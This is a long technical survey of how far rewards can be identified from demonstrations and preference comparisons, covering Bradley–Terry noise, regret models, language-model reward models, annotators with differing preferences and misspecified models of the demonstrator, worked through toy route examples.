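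The sizes of these gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a bus takes the traveller to the start of A with probability q and to the start of C otherwise, and the alternative is a guaranteed trip on B. The bus is better if q is above 4/6. Someone who knows only the order of the routes can tell only that this threshold is between 0 and 1. Skalse and colleagues find that, for this reason, error-free comparisons are one of the few data sources that don't suffice for finding an optimal policy in a random environment.

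All this depends on knowing the form of the noise. Suppose the person follows the rule except on 5 per cent of questions, when they are distracted and answer at random. They now choose A over B 86 per cent of the time and A over C 97 per cent of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the distraction infers gaps of 1.83 and 3.57 instead of the true 2 and 6. The observer's estimate of the threshold for the bus falls from 0.67 to 0.49, so at q = 0.6 they would recommend the bus, even though it is worth −3.4 on average and B is worth −3.

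A third question, comparing B with C, exposes the error. The two estimated gaps imply that B beats C by 1.74, but the answers give 3.13. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gaps among any three options must add up, so asking about all three pairs is an easy test. The test needs enough answers, though, and large gaps are hard to measure because contrary answers are rare. A gap of 6 produces about 25 in 10,000, and a gap of 8 about 3.

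Real datasets often contain only one answer for each pair. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that one choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, so the model has to infer the strength by generalising across comparisons. In a model with features, answers about different pairs act as repeated answers to the same question if the pairs have the same difference in features. The feature map therefore limits how accurate the estimated strength can be.

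Kaufmann and colleagues also use information such as response time, because quick answers often indicate strong preferences. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons by response time and fits rewards whose differences follow that ranking. It ranks each annotator separately because some people are faster than others. In simulations, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match the usual Bradley–Terry fit. The simulated response times depended on preference strength, so the saving with real people depends on how closely their response times track it.

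### When all segments have the same length

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, are less optimistic about comparisons than Skalse and colleagues. They assume that the two segments in a comparison have the same length, as is common in practice. They prove that if people judge segments by the sum of the rewards in them, even unlimited answers can fail to determine the optimal policies in three situations.

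Error-free comparisons between outcomes can fail to identify the best action, because they reveal the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a gain. A person ranks the gain above the safe outcome and the loss below it whether the gain is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if the gain is 11.

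This failure can also occur when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose an agent can quit at once for −2 or carry on for two more steps. A person comparing single steps prefers carrying on to quitting whether each further step is worth −0.5 or −1.5. But carrying on is worth −1 in total in the first case and −3 in the second, so it is better than quitting only in the first. Knox and colleagues extend the example to any fixed segment length by making the path longer.

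Answers with Bradley–Terry noise also fail if the agent can influence when the task ends. Suppose a traveller picking mushrooms can go home after any hour and receive a reward of 0 from then on. The true rewards for successive hours of picking are 3, 1, −1 and −3, because the basket gets heavier. Adding a constant to the reward for every hour of picking can change when it is best to stop.

| Added to each hour | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Best time to stop |
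|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | after 1 hour |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | after 2 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | after 3 hours |

All three rows predict the same answers when a person compares one hour with another, because the constant cancels. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. They report that, without a stopgap fix, learning from both simulated and human answers failed catastrophically in such tasks. They also suggest that this problem may be one reason researchers often give every task a fixed length.

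This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues, who allow more kinds of question. Asking whether the traveller would rather pick for a third hour or go home compares taking a step with taking none, so the constant doesn't cancel. A person with the true rewards would choose the third hour 27 per cent of the time, a rate that matches only the middle row.

The last failure is that comparisons of single-step segments never reveal the discount factor. In the trip to the town, the detour by the inn is better than the direct trip when γ = 0.9, but worse when γ = 0.4, which reduces its value to 0.8. A person comparing single steps gives the same answers in both cases. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use single-step segments, with a whole answer as the step. The discount factor does not matter while a chatbot optimises one answer at a time, but it would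 matter if the same reward guided a long conversation.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, the return that its actions give up compared with the best available actions:

regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a)),

where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a there and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of preferring a segment follows the Bradley–Terry formula with minus its regret in place of its return. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher reward so far. The second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

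They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the optimal policies in all three situations above. A segment without mistakes has a regret of 0, so no other segment can beat it, and the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal. The person must therefore recognise optimal behaviour to give useful answers. In a delivery game with human judges, regret predicted people's preferences better than the sum of rewards did, and the rewards learned using regret led to policies closer to what people wanted.

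The theorem covers only optimal policies in the same environment, and the regret model brings back other ambiguities. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes how much an action gives up, so regret comparisons can't distinguish rewards of 0 and 2 for the two steps by the inn from −9 and 12. Fragment comparisons based on summed rewards can. Regret comparisons leave the reward as ambiguous as soft-optimal demonstrations do, and they lose the advantage in transferring rewards to new environments. Whether comparisons reveal the value of outcomes depends on whether people judge outcomes or decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that the instructions influence which. For complete trips with the same start and no randomness, such as the three routes, the regret and summed-reward models make the same predictions.

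### Comparisons against demonstrations

Under strict optimality, unlimited comparisons narrow the weights more than unlimited demonstrations. A demonstration of route A shows that road is worth at least as much as grass and at least as much as mud, which leaves a third of all possible weights. Comparing B with C adds that grass is worth at least as much as mud, which leaves a sixth. Larian and colleagues generalize this result. Demonstrations rank optimal trajectories above others from the same starting state, whereas comparisons can rank any two trajectories, so comparisons provide every constraint that demonstrations do.

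They also include corrections, in which a person improves the robot's trajectory, and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot. In a small grid with two features and unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range of weights, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest range. One demonstration contrasts the chosen action with every alternative in every state it visits, while a comparison contributes a single inequality. Comparisons matched demonstrations after 15 to 20 questions, but corrections and emergency stops still left a wide range after 20. Demonstrations usually take people more effort, however, so counting pieces of feedback favours them.

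The choice of questions can matter more than the type of feedback. In the mazes with lava, randomly chosen emergency stops gave more information about the reward than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops mostly came just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

Larian and colleagues' claim that comparisons always leave a strictly smaller range than demonstrations is false when there is only one weight. Suppose road is worth 0 and the only feature is the number of off-road cells, with weight u. A has one off-road cell, and B and C have three each. Demonstrating A instead of B shows that u can't be positive. Preferring A to B or C shows the same, and comparing B with C shows nothing because their counts are equal. An inequality about a single weight can reveal only its sign, so after one informative demonstration, even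 unlimited comparisons rule out nothing more.

The proof relies on the claim that demonstrations don't determine how two suboptimal trajectories rank, but they do when there is only one weight. An assumption in the appendix excludes such cases by requiring at least one comparison that the demonstrations don't already imply, which makes comparisons superior almost by definition. The assumption usually holds with several weights, but it fails if A and B are the only routes.

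Larian and colleagues' ranking also applies only to people who never make mistakes. A soft-optimal traveller's choices among the three routes reveal both differences in return, so comparing the routes adds no information. Comparisons still help with fragments, different starting states and random outcomes.

Demonstrations can also add information that comparisons lack. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone whenever each reveals something about the reward that the other doesn't. For example, error-free comparisons show that A beats B and B beats C, and observing whether a strict maximiser takes the bus at various values of q shows the relative sizes of the two gaps.

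### Reward models for language models

Training a chatbot on comparisons usually starts with a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual data as choices between two answers to the same prompt, with the Bradley–Terry rule applied to the difference between their scores. Adding any number b(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x therefore changes no prediction, so the comparisons leave one constant undetermined for each prompt.

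Comparisons between answers to the same prompt provide no evidence about whether a joke is better than a medical answer. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2 and 1 to two answers to a medical question, and 5 and 4 to two jokes written for another prompt. Scores of 1 and 0 for the jokes would fit the comparisons equally well. This is harmless when training a chatbot, because the chatbot is trained to give the best answers to each prompt separately, but it matters if someone blocks every answer that scores below 1.5 or uses low average scores to find the topics on which the chatbot does badly.

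The same ambiguity remains in methods that skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the chatbot directly on comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) show in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that its implied reward contains a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison.

Reward models often score an answer with a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of hidden features, the numbers a language model produces when it reads the prompt and answer. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features and GPT-3 has 12,288. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the head to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, so the data constrain the weights only in the directions in which the features of compared answers differ.

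The comparisons again form the matrix ΔF, with one row for each. If the features stay fixed, 1,000 comparisons leave at least 3,096 of the 4,096 directions unconstrained. More comparisons help only if they add new directions. If both answers in every pair are polite, the data may not constrain the direction that separates polite answers from rude ones. Gradient descent, the usual way of fitting the head, then leaves the weight in that direction at its arbitrary starting value. A chatbot trained on the score can still produce rude answers, and their scores may be unrelated to what people want.

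A linear head also restricts the shift for each prompt to what the features can express. This can make scores for different prompts look comparable, but that comparability comes from the features, since nobody was asked to compare answers across prompts. In practice, developers usually train the network that produces the features along with the head. The number of free directions then describes only the last layer, and training can change the features to separate answers that previously had similar ones.

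### What merged features do to a comparison

A person with the traveller's reward prefers B to C 98 per cent of the time. With a feature map that merges road and off-road, B and C get the same score whatever the model's weights, so the model predicts 50 per cent.

Comparisons expose this fault quickly if the observer asks for a comparison of B and C. If the two were equally good, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten answers in a row favouring B. The observer had to watch about 100 trips to get similar evidence, because the traveller used A on most of them.

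Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy on new comparisons, which reveals the fault only if the test includes such pairs. Suppose half the questions compare A with B and the other half compare A with C. The merged model always picks A and is right 94 per cent of the time, the best any model could do. If a third of the questions compare B with C, its accuracy falls to 79 per cent, while a model that distinguishes all three kinds of ground reaches 95 per cent.

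The equivalent test for a language model is to look for pairs of answers that have nearly the same features, but where people strongly agree on which answer is better. Accuracy near 50 per cent is not enough to show a fault, because people may be divided. Several people have to judge the same pair to distinguish a fault from real disagreement.

### Connecting the comparisons

Without a feature map, whether the data determine all the scores depends on which options people have compared. We can draw a graph with a point for each option and a line between each compared pair. Each line gives the difference between two scores, and adding the differences along a path gives the difference between the scores at its ends. If no path connects two groups of options, all the scores in one group can shift by the same amount without changing the predictions for any compared pair, so there is one free constant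 for each separate group.

Suppose people compare A with B, and C with D, where D is the route with two road cells and two mud cells. The observer learns that A beats B by 2 and that D beats C by 1, but not whether C is better than A. Comparing B with C as well would connect the two pairs and leave only one unknown constant, shared by all four routes.

Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't show how scores relate across prompts, so each prompt's scores are determined only up to their own constant. Removing these separate constants would require asking people to compare answers to different prompts and choose the one that better answers its own prompt. People may find that hard to judge, but only comparisons of this kind link scores across prompts.

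A feature map can connect the groups by assumption, since it represents a grass cell the same way on every route. The choice of pairs still matters. A differs from B only in having road where B has grass, and D differs from C in the same way. If the features are the three kinds of ground, both comparisons therefore give the same direction, and the reward for mud remains unconstrained even though C and D contain it. Comparing B with C adds the missing direction, and the data then predict every choice between four-cell routes, including ones that nobody has compared.

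With few answers, a connected comparison graph doesn't guarantee finite score estimates. If an option loses every comparison in the data, lowering its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. The estimates are finite only if no group of options wins every comparison against the rest.

### Annotators with different preferences

So far, every answer has come from people with the same reward. A dataset from many annotators gives only the average of their choices, and very different populations can have the same average. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B by 4 and the other half prefer B to A by 4. Together they choose A half the time, and so would a population where everyone is indifferent between A and B.

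*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a paper from October 2026, separates such cases by the kind of data they require: anonymous choices between two options, repeated answers from the same person, or choices in which people may abstain. It proves that anonymous two-way choices alone can't support decisions that depend on why people disagree. Asking each person twice separates the populations in the example, because the two answers agree 96 per cent of the time in the divided population and 50 per cent in the indifferent one. An option to abstain helps identify people who have no strict preference and would otherwise have to pick a side.

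Pooling answers from people with different preferences can also make the fitted reward favour the wrong option. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A to B by a reward difference of 1, and the rest prefer B to A by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the group chooses A 52 per cent of the time, so a fit to the pooled answers ranks A slightly higher. But the average difference in reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B has the higher average reward. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens for strong preferences, so a minority with strong preferences has less influence on the fit than on the average reward.

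*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual methods can't repair this with anonymous data, because no M-estimator, a class that includes most practical learning methods, can reliably estimate how much the difference in reward varies between people. Two answers from each person are enough to estimate this variance, and the paper uses it to correct direct preference optimisation. The correction is only a first-order approximation. It also assumes that people's rewards are on a common scale, and it can't distinguish a person who answers very consistently from one who cares a great deal.

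Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result that comparisons of two answers can't identify the full distribution of preferences, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Rankings help partly because they link several judgments by the same person, which anonymous comparisons don't.

Pooling comparisons from different people can produce preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose one third of people rank three routes A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a cycle. The triangle test detects the cycle but can't distinguish a mixture of people from one person with circular preferences.

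### Can the data identify the relevant features?

Several methods are designed to separate the relevant features of an answer from spurious ones such as its length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proposes isolating the hidden variables behind people's true preferences and training the reward model only on those. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the hidden features into a part the reward may depend on and a part it may not, and adds a penalty when the second part contains information that helps predict people's choices.

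The second paper proves that data from several environments can identify the relevant factors up to an invertible transformation. An environment here is a source of prompts and answers with its own mix of spurious properties. The theorem needs these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| One can recover all relevant and spurious factors from the hidden features | An accurate and an inaccurate answer have the same features, as B and C do on the merged map |
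| Environments differ only in the spurious factors, and the reward depends on the relevant ones in the same way everywhere | One environment has harder questions, so its answers are also less accurate |
| Any dependence on a spurious factor would show up as a difference between at least two environments | Better answers are longer in all the data |
| The learned features have the same distribution in every environment | Training doesn't enforce this |
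| The relevant factors contain nothing superfluous for predicting the reward, and the learned features are enough to predict it | The reward also depends on the prompt alone, which comparisons can't reveal |

The proof relies on the learned features having the same distribution in every environment. Features that depended on a spurious factor would have different distributions in some environments, so the learned features can depend only on the relevant factors. They also can't merge two values of the relevant factors, because the reward could then be predicted from less information than the assumptions allow.

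The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem of a weak feature map, since it first assumes that the map hides nothing. Identifying the features up to an invertible transformation also doesn't identify the reward, as with the robot that had learned its position in the muddy field. The training method doesn't use environment labels. It removes information about people's choices from the excluded part, which is different from giving the learned features the same distribution in every environment.

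The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. In one test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to both equally often. A standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than when trained on the original data, while theirs was 1.7 points less accurate.

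In another test, they changed the final answer of a correct mathematical solution to a wrong one and left everything else the same. The standard model gave the altered solution a lower score in 65 per cent of cases, and the new model did so in 86 per cent. In the other 14 per cent, the new model scored the altered solution at least as highly as the original.

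## When the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong

Even with unlimited trips and comparisons, an observer can identify a reward only if they know how the person turns rewards into choices. So far we have assumed a rule for this, such as soft-optimal choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer must infer the rule as well as the reward.

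### A reward and its negative

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a planner is a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward fits with some planner, because one possible planner returns π for every reward.

Negating both the planner and the reward gives a less artificial example. If the planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) fits the demonstrations whenever (p, R) does.

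| | Original pair | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on road, grass and mud | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Returns of A, B and C | −1, −3, −7 | 1, 3, 7 |
| Probability of a route is proportional to | exp(G) | exp(−G) |
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 | 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 |

The reversed traveller loves mud and is very bad at getting it. A robot that tried to help this traveller would take C.

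Observing more environments doesn't help, because both pairs predict the same choices even if A closes, the shortcut opens or the discount factor changes. This problem is worse than the ambiguity that Amin and Singh called experimental, which the right environment removes. Comparisons don't help either if the planner also determines the answers. Someone who wants mud but tends to name the worse option gives the same answers as the original traveller.

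### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a demonstrator model and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Negating both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so choosing the simplest pair that fits the demonstrations can't separate a reward from its negative.

A preference for short descriptions also favours some useless pairs. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns π. Another combines a planner that considers only the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Each takes only a few more lines than a program for π. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because applying its planner to its reward produces π. The useless pairs are therefore always close to the shortest.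 This holds even if the shortest description of the traveller's behaviour goes through their real preferences, because a useless pair can include that description in its planner and still set the reward to zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a pair most people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to account for the size of every bias, for example why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on this conjecture.

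The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right pair is the shortest, but only by already knowing the right pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, since each useless pair has one trivial part.

### Assumptions that settle it

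People constantly infer each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak ones will be enough. For instance, assuming that people take better routes more often than worse ones is enough to rule out the reversed traveller.

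The observer can also learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known. If a firm pays the traveller a published rate for each route, the observer can see how often the traveller chooses the better-paid one. Applying the result to unpaid trips assumes that the traveller wants the money and chooses in the same way on both kinds of trip. These assumptions are easier to defend than full rationality. In 2019, Shah and colleagues learned the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with this.

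Evidence other than behaviour can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand but whose opponent, Bob, is betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, reading the code would show whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. For a human Alice, we would have to know what the activity in her brain represents, which is much harder.

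### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

Suppose the observer assumes a rule f while the person follows a different rule g. The observer returns some reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. Skalse and Abate say that f tolerates g if every such pair R₁ and R₂ is equivalent for the intended use, and they work out which rules g each standard model tolerates.

| Assumed rule | When the best policy comes out right | When the ranking of all policies comes out right |
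|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | Only if the rule is exactly right | Never guaranteed, except in trivial environments |
| Boltzmann-rational | Every action has some chance, and the best actions are the most likely | At most the noise level is wrong |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | At most the noise level is wrong |

The result for strict optimality has a short proof. The model treats the observed actions as exactly the best ones. If this is true for every reward, the person always takes exactly the best actions, so the model is correct.

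A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the traveller has λ = 1 and the observer assumes λ = 2, the inferred gaps between the routes double from 2 and 4 to 4 and 8, and the weights become (c, c − 2, c − 6), but the ranking stays the same. This holds even if the noise level depends on the reward, as it would if people chose more carefully when more was at stake.

The Boltzmann model can be wrong in many more ways and still identify the best policy. Suppose the traveller is distracted on 5 per cent of trips and picks a route at random. A is still the most likely route, so the observer correctly infers that A is best. But the observer infers a gap of 1.88 instead of 2 between A and B, and 1.93 instead of 4 between B and C. This makes C look much less bad than it is, so a gamble between A and C can wrongly seem better than B, as with distracted answers to comparisons.

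Even confusing the two exponential rules can cause an error. Suppose a traveller can take a direct road worth 1 or turn off towards three paths worth 0.5 each. A soft-optimal traveller with λ = 1 turns off 65 per cent of the time, because the choice of three paths adds an entropy bonus. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality would conclude that turning off leads to something worth 1.6.

### Small errors in the discount factor and the transition probabilities

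None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor if actions affect what happens next. The traveller can go straight to the town for a reward of 1, or go by the inn for 0 and then 2. The true discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but the observer assumes 0.89. Rewards of 1 for the direct trip, 89.02 for going to the inn and −98 for going on to the town fit the traveller's behaviour perfectly, because the observer values the detour at 89.02 − 0.89 × 98 = 1.8. At the true discount factor, the detour is worth only 0.82 under these rewards, so the direct trip looks better.

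Errors in the transition probabilities have the same effect, because huge rewards of opposite sign can cancel under the assumed probabilities but not under the real ones. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in either quantity, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards stays below half its maximum.

A small error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. A traveller with weights of 0, −0.001 and −0.003 takes each route about a third of the time, and so does one with the opposite weights. Their route probabilities differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. Ruling out rewards with small values doesn't solve this, because shaping can make the values large without affecting behaviour.

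Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also have a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any dataset one can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. However, the construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen in practice. Their main result is that, under two assumptions,

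expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the states the person visits. The assumptions are that the data single out one set of weights and that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least c as the weights change. D itself grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

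The two papers disagree mainly because Hong and colleagues assume the reward can be identified, while Skalse and Abate consider every reward that fits, including absurd ones like 89.02 and −98. If the observer already knows that the direct trip is worth 1 and going to the inn is worth 0, assuming 0.89 leads it to infer 2.02 for the last step instead of 2, an error of about 1 per cent.

The bound can still be too loose to be useful. On the three routes, with road fixed at 0, c can't exceed the variance of mud cells per trip, which is about 0.009, so 2/c is over 200. Hong and colleagues' limit on D is also loose. It is about 7.3 with four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, but even a completely predictable person's choices diverge from random choice among those actions by only 1.4.

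In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the demonstrator improved. They simulated people who were impatient or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and mixed it in growing proportions into a near-optimal model. In each test the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which allows little of the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe.

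An imperfect model of the demonstrator can do a lot of harm even when the reward is identifiable. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the right model of a person's bias with inference that always assumes Boltzmann-rationality. The wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves, some of which made the reward easier to infer. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the larger reward isn't much better.

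Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward can help, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction. A feature map can therefore protect against errors in the behaviour model by excluding absurd rewards, but it causes masking if it excludes the true one.

### People whose preferences change over time

All three standard models use exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025) examine the consequences for IRL in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

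Exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes people change their minds just because time has passed. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). They can also go home (0) before or after buying. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, so the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, and buying looks worthwhile. Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

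The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it.

Suppose the person is naive and chooses with Boltzmann noise at λ = 1. They buy the membership 73 per cent of the time, but then exercise only 27 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and Boltzmann-rationality, with going home worth 0, concludes that buying a membership is worth 1 in itself, whatever the discount factor, when its true reward is −1. Under the observer's model, the person knows they will probably go home, so the purchase must be rewarding in itself.

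Using the right model would correct this prediction but wouldn't identify the reward. Skalse and Abate show that when people choose noisily, whether they are naive or sophisticated, their behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, as with exponential discounting. In the gym example, rewards of 1 for buying, 2 for exercising and −6 for the aftermath produce the same behaviour as the true rewards. But a patient planner with γ = 0.9 would exercise under the true rewards and go home under these alternative ones.

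They prove that this problem is very general in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. If the person and the planner give different relative weights to a reward one step away, then for every true reward there is another that fits the person's behaviour equally well but leads the planner to behave differently. This requires only that the person can influence the chance of reaching at least one later state.

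A robot that knew this person's true rewards still wouldn't know whether to help them exercise or let them go home. That depends on whether their preferences when they bought the membership count for more than their current ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Telling a wrong model from a weak feature map

The feature map that merges road and off-road wrongly makes B and C equally likely. Changing the assumed noise level can't fix this, because it multiplies every difference in return by the same number, and the difference between B and C is 0. Any other rule that gives equal probabilities to equal returns fails too, including the reversed planner and the distracted traveller. An observer who is confident that the traveller follows such a rule can therefore conclude that the features are wrong.

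However, a different behaviour model can explain the misfit. Suppose travellers dislike grass and mud equally, with an off-road weight of −1, but hardly any know that C exists. They then take A about 88 per cent of the time and B about 12 per cent, as observed. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options a person is choosing from can be catastrophic for reward inference.

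More trips under the same conditions can't separate the two explanations. The observer has to change what travellers know or which kinds of ground they choose between.

| Test | If mud is worse than grass | If travellers don't know about C |
|---|---|---|
| Put up a sign to C | C stays at 0.2 per cent of trips | C rises to about 11 per cent, level with B |
| Describe B and C and ask which is better | 98 per cent prefer B | 50 per cent prefer B |
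| Close A and C, and open D with a sign | 95 per cent take B | 27 per cent take B |

These tests distinguish between two specific explanations. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, no test of behaviour can rule out the possibility that a traveller always avoids mud without disliking it.

Adding features can also hide a wrong behaviour model. If an observer of the gym-goer starts with a map that has no feature for buying a membership, the exponential model fits badly. Adding that feature, with a weight of 1, makes the fit perfect. The observer would seem to have found a missing feature, when the real fault was the assumed discounting. Offering a membership while the gym is closed would reveal the mistake, because the model predicts that the person would buy it 73 per cent of the time and the true rate is 27 per cent.

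The measure β, which estimates how closely a person follows the modelled reward, doesn't separate the two faults either. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of the person. A robot can still respond sensibly without knowing which fault it has. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot learns less from corrections that look irrational given its features. This greatly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections and preserved performance when the corrections were relevant. But the robot doesn't learn what it was missing, so the next correction of the same kind will look just as irrational.

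## Using a reward that is only partly identified

An observer who has compared environments, asked questions and checked the model of the demonstrator may still find that several rewards fit the data. They can pick one, keep them all, or look for a decision that is tolerable under all of them. Each option relies on something that isn't in the data.

### Fixing a normalisation

A normalisation is an extra condition that only one of the fitting rewards satisfies. The economists' anchor, a fixed reward for one action in every state, is the best-known kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises it to a fixed weighted average of the rewards in each state:

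Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

The observer chooses the weights μ and the values g. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state add up to zero.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the rewards that fit are λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], with v free. Substituting this into the condition gives

v(s) = g(s) − λ Σ μ(a | s) log π(a | s) + γ Σ μ(a | s) E[v(s′)].

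This is the equation for the expected return of someone who follows the policy μ and earns g(s) − λ log π(a | s) at each step, so it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The observer can therefore estimate π with any classifier, compute v with a standard policy evaluation method, and then calculate the reward.

The trip to the town, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, shows where the uniqueness comes from. Each row below fits the traveller's choices perfectly.

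| Normalisation | Direct trip | Going to the inn | Inn to town |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct trip and the step from the inn are worth 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rewards in each place add up to 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The average reward is 0.31 at the start and 2 at the inn | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the last row has the true rewards. Its averages could come from a survey in which travellers rate the stage they have just finished without saying which way they went. Such a survey adds information about the reward, while the zeros in the other rows are set by convention.

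The paper proves that, as long as the environment stays the same, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits the data. A normalisation therefore matters only if the environment changes or the reward itself is to be interpreted. With γ = 0.4, the direct trip is better than the inn under the true rewards (1 against 0.8), but the inn is better under both normalisations with zeros.

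Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, proves that a true normalisation, which only picks a representative from each group of equivalent answers, never narrows the range of values a quantity could have. If the quantity differs between equivalent rewards, the data don't identify it, and a single reported value comes from the normalisation. Percentages are especially risky. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000 per cent in Celsius but 3.6 per cent in Kelvin. Similarly, route C's return is seven times as bad as A's under the true weights (−7 against −1) but only about one and a half times as bad under the weights −3, −4 and −6 (−19 against −13), although the difference is 6 in both cases.

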